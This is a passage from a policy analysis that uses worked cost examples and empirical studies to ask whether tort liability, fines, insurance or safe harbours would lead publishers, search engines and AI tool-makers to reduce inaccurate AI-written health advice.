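2. Injured readers find out what harmed them, sue and win.
3. The company has enough money to pay.
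4. The company does not remove accurate text along with the inaccurate.

### A publisher deciding whether to review its pages

The effect of liability depends heavily on how many pages are harmful, how much harm they cause, and how much review costs and improves them. In an invented example, a site has 10,000 pages of advice, and 5% of them contain an error that will hurt someone. Each harmful page causes $2,000 of harm on average. Qualified reviewers charge $40 a page and would cut the share of harmful pages to 1%.

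| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $0 | $400,000 |
| Harmful pages | 500 | 100 |
| Harm to readers | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

Review costs $400,000 and prevents $800,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. The publisher, however, compares the $400,000 with what it would save in damages. If s is the share of all harm that it has to pay for, review saves it money only when

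s × $800,000 > $400,000

which means that it must expect to pay for more than half of the harm. An American publisher can currently expect to pay for almost none, because courts have nearly always refused to impose a duty of care.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which the publisher still pays for the 100 harmful pages that its reviewers miss. A negligence rule would give it a stronger reason to review, because it would owe nothing even for the missed pages if a court accepted review as reasonable care. Review would then save s × $1,000,000, and the publisher would pay for it once s passed 40%.

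Review may also work less well than this, as CNET's errors suggest. If it reduced the share of harmful pages only to 3%, it would prevent $400,000 of harm, equal to its cost, so even a fully liable publisher would have no reason to pay for it.

However, the publisher could review only some of its pages. If 1,000 pages about medicines accounted for $600,000 of the preventable harm, reviewing only those would cost $40,000, and the publisher would do it if it expected to pay for more than about 7% of that harm. An automated check could cost even less. Suppose a second model compares every page with a drug database for 40 cents a page and cuts the share of harmful pages from 5% to 4%. This would cost $4,000 and prevent $200,000 of harm, so it would be worthwhile for the publisher if it expected to pay for more than 2% of that harm. Weak liability might therefore be enough to make publishers add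 cheap checks, but it would take much stronger liability to make them hire experts to read every page.

### A tool-maker with a thousand customers

Suppose that 1,000 such sites use the same writing tool and that, without review, their pages cause $1 billion of harm. The tool-maker could spend $20 million on a safeguard that removes 10% of the errors, which would prevent $100 million of harm. It will buy the safeguard only if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm.

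The safeguard prevents $5 of harm for every dollar spent, but only 10% of the total harm. Publishers' reviews at all 1,000 sites would cost $400 million and prevent $800 million of harm, or $2 for every dollar spent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to chains of companies like this one. It argues that when several parties can each reduce harm, any party that faces no liability has reason to invest too little in doing so. That is true, but dividing liability can also weaken everyone's incentive. If a court split full compensation equally, each publisher would pay for half of the harm from its pages, which isn't enough to make it review them. The tool-maker would buy its safeguard, and $900 million of harm would remain. If the publishers paid for everything, they would all review their pages and only $200 million of harm would remain. The safeguard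 would then prevent at most $20 million more, which is no more than it costs.

Tool-maker liability is therefore most useful where publishers won't check the advice or can't pay. Even then, its usefulness depends on which tool-maker is liable, because a large model developer could afford a $20 million safeguard but a vendor as small as Rytr could not.

### How often injured readers would be paid

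The share of harm a company pays for depends on how likely injured readers are to realize what caused the injury, sue, and recover their losses. Suppose that one injured reader in five realizes that a web page caused the injury, a quarter of those readers sue, and half of those who sue recover their full loss. The company then pays for 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of the harm. At that rate, the publisher might pay for the 40-cent check but not for expert review, and the tool-maker would not pay for its safeguard.

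Nobody knows what share of the harms caused by inaccurate AI-written advice leads to payment. Medicine offers a rough but discouraging comparison. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that injuries from poor care are common, that patients seldom pursue claims and that only a small fraction of injuries lead to payment. Causation is harder to prove for advice found through search, because a searcher may have read four pages and a summary, whereas a patient knows which hospital treated him.

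Small losses rarely reach court. Shavell counts lawyers' fees, the litigants' time and the running of the courts among the costs of liability. If the $2,000 of harm from one page is split equally among ten savers, none of them will hire a lawyer to recover $200.

Deaths and severe injuries are different. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit filed by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. This suit and the claims by Winters and Nelson's parents concern chatbots, which usually save their conversations, so a chatbot company probably has more reason to fear a lawsuit than a search engine or publisher that makes the same error.

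**Multiplying damages.** In theory, a court could correct for the missing claims by making each successful one larger:

damages = harm ÷ share of harm that leads to payment

If a company expects to pay for only 2.5% of the harm it causes, awards would have to be 40 times the loss to make it pay for all of it, so a reader who lost $2,000 would receive $80,000. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, but usually only for conduct worse than carelessness, and constitutional law generally keeps them below ten times the compensation. With punitive damages of nine times the loss, the total award would be ten times the loss, and the company would expect to pay for 25% of the harm. That would persuade the tool-maker to buy its safeguard, but not the publisher to hire reviewers. Larger awards would also encourage more injured people to sue, along with some whom the page did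 not injure.

A regulator could fine publishers without waiting for an injured reader to sue. It could have experts check a random sample of 200 pages from each site, which would cost $8,000 at $40 a page. They would find about ten harmful pages on the unreviewed site and about two on the reviewed one, a large enough gap to tell the sites apart most of the time. If the regulator used the sample to estimate the total number of harmful pages on a site, a fine of $2,000 for each would give an inspected publisher the same incentive as full liability. But if it inspected only one site in ten, the fine would have to be ten times higher. Injured readers would receive none of the money, and in the United States a fine for inaccurate health information that doesn't advertise anything would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

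### Companies that cannot pay

If the publisher in the example has assets of $300,000, it will never pay for the full review, however certain the lawsuits are, because the review costs $400,000 and the most it can lose is $300,000. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell gives the example of a business with $30,000, which treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In his formula, a company that is not averse to risk and has assets y smaller than L minimizes x + p(x)y, and so spends too little on care.

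Somewhat richer publishers have the same problem. Suppose that readers recover all of their losses and the publisher has $500,000. Under strict liability, it owes $1 million without review and loses everything. If it spends $400,000 on review, it still owes $200,000 and also loses everything. A publisher gains from review only if its assets exceed $600,000. Under a negligence rule that accepts review as reasonable care, a publisher that reviews owes no damages, so it gains if its assets exceed $400,000. Shavell proves this result in general and concludes that the problem is less severe under negligence.

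Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from "disappearing" defendants, whom nobody brings to court. A website run anonymously through a foreign shell company could be both. Multiplying damages can make up for the defendants who are never sued, but not for a defendant's inability to pay.

Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's business with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. So a legislature would have to require the insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds strong evidence from environmental liability that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause take less care, and that requiring insurance can improve outcomes.

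Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful the customer is, and to weaken care when the insurer cannot, according to Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). An insurer could check a health website's care fairly easily by asking for the reviewers' records and testing a few dozen pages. With full compensation, a fair premium would be $1 million for the unreviewed site and $200,000 for the reviewed one, so the savings would cover the cost of review. The requirement could also force out small publishers whose pages are useful, a drawback that Shavell acknowledges.

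Insurers may not want to sell this coverage, however, and a mandate would amount to a ban if publishers could not buy a policy. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) studies the effect of insurance exclusions for generative AI that began in January 2026. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) still treats insurance as a remedy for AI legal services, because early-stage companies with limited funds run many of them.

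### Malpractice liability and the quality of care

The arithmetic above describes what companies would do if they calculated this way. The best evidence on whether people respond to liability comes from American medicine, where patients have sued doctors for decades under rules that vary by state.

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of how the risk of being sued relates to the quality of care. They counted some studies under more than one outcome.

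| Outcome | Studies | No association found | Some or limited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths in other kinds of care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that pooling subtle legal changes with other measures of risk may have pushed the result towards no effect. It also said that doctors often misunderstand the law and don't respond to actual differences in their exposure. In line with this, *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensive medicine, meaning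 care given partly to avoid lawsuits, compared with 64% in the five lowest-risk states.

A newer and larger review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. The two economists assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence, many of which compared states before and after they changed their laws. Caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduced the amount of treatment, except in diagnostics and childbirth, with no clear harm to patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from such caps, funded the work. The economists also admit that a study may find no effect only because it was too imprecise to detect one.

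The main evidence in favour of deterrence is Zabinski and Black (2022), *The deterrent effect of tort law*. The study compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which introduced caps on medical malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, with other states. Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law’s ability* reproduces an abstract reporting "consistent evidence that patient safety generally falls after the reforms". Courtemanche and Garuccio note that non-fatal incidents rose, but that the study found no clear effect on deaths in hospital. Evidence on driving is just as unsettled. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, calls the deterrent effect of accident law on motorists debatable after nearly a dozen studies.

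These results may understate how much liability could affect publishers. Doctors can lose their licences, have colleagues who watch them and see their patients in person, so an extra lawsuit may add little pressure. A company that posts forty thousand articles without reading them has none of those pressures. Introducing liability where there was none could therefore have more effect than slightly reducing existing liability.

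One American study comes close to testing that difference. Frakes and Gruber, whose work Courtemanche and Garuccio describe, studied military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice. The immunity reduced diagnostic tests and inpatient spending, but they found no evidence that it affected childbirth outcomes. Military doctors are still trained and supervised, however, so they are only loosely comparable to an unsupervised website.

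The standard of care the law sets may matter more than the size of the damages. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, mainly in areas where care had been poor. Caps on damages did not measurably worsen care. Mass-generated health sites would be the obvious equivalent of those areas, and a rule specifying which pages a pharmacist must read might improve their accuracy more than a vague threat of large damages.

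### Accurate pages lost with the inaccurate

A publisher can also avoid liability by deleting pages. In the example, 5% of unreviewed pages are harmful and each of those causes $2,000 of harm, an average of $100 per page. Review costs $40 per page and cuts the average harm to $20. A publisher that has to pay for all of the harm will therefore keep a page only if it earns at least $60. If each page earned $30, the publisher would delete all 10,000, including the 9,500 that were not harmful.

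Readers would lose little if the 9,500 deleted pages all repeated what hospitals and charities already publish, but they would lose more if some gave correct answers that were hard to find elsewhere. The publisher might delete those pages anyway, because it earns advertising income from a page but isn't paid for its value to readers.

Copyright law has long shown how online services behave when keeping material up is risky. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a service that promptly removes material after a complaint keeps its protection from liability. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material targeted did not match the work it had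 supposedly copied.

A critique on a University of Akron blog points out that the sample contained 1,826 requests and covered only one search engine. Google also helped fund the research. The 30% figure measures doubtful requests, not how much lawful material anyone removed.

A Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) survey of the research describes a 2004 experiment in which a Dutch campaign group posted a famous nineteenth-century essay with ten internet providers and then sent them false copyright complaints. Seven took the essay down. The results were more reassuring in a study of Israeli web pages, where at least 88% of the genuine copyright requests concerned clear infringements and only 5% probably did not. The survey's writer, who used to work on removals at Google, notes that many of these studies came from people with an interest in free expression, and that failures to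 remove unlawful material have received less attention.

A complaint system for medical errors would probably produce more mistakes than the one for copyright, because assessing a drug interaction is harder for a moderator than comparing two songs. It would also attract abuse. For example, a company that sells herbal capsules could file a complaint against a page that accurately warns that the capsules cause bleeding.

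Evidence from social media is harder to interpret. The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* tracked nearly 1.3 million comments on large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in 2023. Legal experts judged that 87.5% to 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful. The share was highest in Germany, where a law imposed heavy fines for leaving illegal content online. But the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and some of the lawful comments were spam.

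A system of appeals can reduce wrongful removals. *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) tested one in a laboratory experiment. The creator of removed content could pay a deposit and appeal to an outside body, and the service refunded the deposit if the creator won. Participants playing the services then removed less of the lawful content. This could suit health pages well. A patients' charity would pay to defend its guide to blood thinners, while a publisher with forty thousand unread articles would probably not appeal most removals.

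Techdirt suggests that if higher courts uphold the Munich ruling, Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, and some chatbot companies might leave any country that adopted the same approach. It also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable. Losing summaries would be less serious than losing web pages, because the links underneath would remain. It is unknown whether German searchers would then get better health advice.

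### The FOSTA exception to Section 230

Congress has already tried to change the behaviour of websites by narrowing Section 230. In 2018 it passed FOSTA, which made online services liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Two days after the Senate passed it on March 21, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its entire personals section in the United States. On April 6, before the president signed the law, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertising.

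Few of the lawsuits that Congress had in mind were brought. *Sex Trafficking*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that by March 2021 prosecutors had charged the new crime once and no court had awarded damages under the new provision. Many people who ran sites in this market moved them overseas, and buyers and sellers scattered across other platforms, which made it harder for the police to gather evidence.

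NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, argues in *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* that technology companies lobbied for wording that made the law almost useless to survivors, and that courts then applied it too narrowly.

Researchers disagree about the effect on trafficking itself. Helen Zeng and her colleagues earlier found that closing the two sites had no effect on the number of trafficking cases. A later conference draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, looked at prices instead. Prices for the youngest people advertised rose by 7% to 17% relative to older ones, as one would expect if fewer minors were being sold. The draft relies mainly on one review site that lists nobody as under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor. They also found that some of the remaining advertising sites had tightened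 their rules on underage victims.

FOSTA is an imperfect guide to AI-written advice, because it dealt with deliberate crime and its effects are hard to separate from those of the seizure of Backpage. Craigslist's reaction is still instructive, because it closed a whole section within two days, without waiting to be sued, and removed lawful advertisements in the process.

Harmful material can also move elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) estimated that one website gained about 103 more posts a week in its AI-generated category than it would have without a crackdown on deepfake pornography, although another section stayed flat. A publisher of health articles could likewise move abroad to avoid liability, but it would still need a search engine to bring it readers. This is one reason to consider making search engines liable as well.

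### What companies changed after complaints and lawsuits

Several companies have changed their AI products after someone sued or threatened to. Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued in 2024, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, sued it over his death. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. The changes were also meant to make the products safer for children, rather than to make their advice more accurate.

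The German cases come closer to showing that liability reduces inaccurate advice, since Aesthetify and Google each corrected a particular falsehood after a complaint. Publicity can have the same effect, as Google's removals after the Guardian report showed. Nobody appears to have measured whether any lawsuit reduced the overall error rate of an AI product.

Some companies change their contracts instead of their products. OpenAI's terms, for example, ban tailored legal advice, but that doesn't stop ChatGPT from giving it. Contracts can also make a product more dangerous. In the pharmacy-leaflet case, PDX restored the version of the leaflet that lacked the rash warning only after Safeway agreed to cover PDX's losses, so PDX's caution had depended partly on who would pay.

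### Choosing who should pay

| Who pays | Precaution it might take | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Have experts read risky pages, or delete them | Often cannot pay, or nobody can find it |
| Search engine | Check or withhold summaries on dangerous questions | Easy to withhold good answers too |
| Tool-maker | Build one check into every customer's tool | Hard to prove whose tool wrote a page |
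| Whoever failed to check | Keep records of proper checks | Readers injured by a checked page get nothing |

Publisher liability puts the cost on the company best able to catch the error, in line with Calabresi's principle. It would work for a large health site with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would do little about the worst mass-generated sites, whose owners can close one company and open another.

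A search company can pay damages, and readers can identify it. Google may also be able to look up what its summary said. Liability for summaries would therefore cover errors that came from a website whose owner can't be traced. But Google might withhold far too many summaries, because it would lose little money if it still showed advertisements beside the ordinary links. Extending liability to the links would be worse, because Google could protect itself by listing only hospitals and government agencies, and accurate small sites would lose their readers.

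A court could also hold several companies liable together. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any one defendant at fault, who can then try to recover a share from the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) recommends this for generative AI after an experiment in which mock jurors shifted blame from the AI system to its user. In the two-medicines example, the tool's user is the publisher. Without joint and several liability, if a jury put most of the blame on a bankrupt publisher, the injured man would recover only the tool-maker's small share.

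Joint and several liability protects victims better than it encourages care, since a careful company may end up paying for a careless one. Some evidence from medicine supports this. Courtemanche and Garuccio found six results in which childbirth care improved after states limited this kind of liability, three with no clear effect and none in which care got worse. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* argues that its proposal is worthwhile even though it could slow down small developers, because it would strengthen the incentive to invest in safety.

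Under a safe harbour, the law would make publishers liable for injuries from unchecked medical pages but exempt those that could show they had checked properly. In the example, a publisher that qualifies spends $40 on a page in total, compared with $60 under strict liability. A page that earns $50 would still be worth publishing, so readers would lose fewer accurate pages, but they would bear the remaining $200,000 of harm themselves. The exemption would have no effect in the United States until courts or legislatures first imposed a duty on publishers.

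This idea has been debated in medicine for years. A report published by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, listed safe harbours for doctors who follow clinical guidelines among several "less tested reforms". Frakes and Jena found that care improved where the law demanded a higher standard, which offers some support for the idea.

The exemption's effect would depend largely on what counted as a check. If the 40-cent automated check qualified, almost every publisher would choose it over the $40 review, and the site would keep 400 harmful pages instead of 100. If only a pharmacist's signature qualified, some publishers would pay pharmacists to sign pages without reading them, and nobody would develop better automated checks. A legislature could avoid both problems by basing the exemption on results. An independent auditor would test a random sample of pages, and the publisher would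 qualify if few enough were harmful, whatever kind of check it had used.
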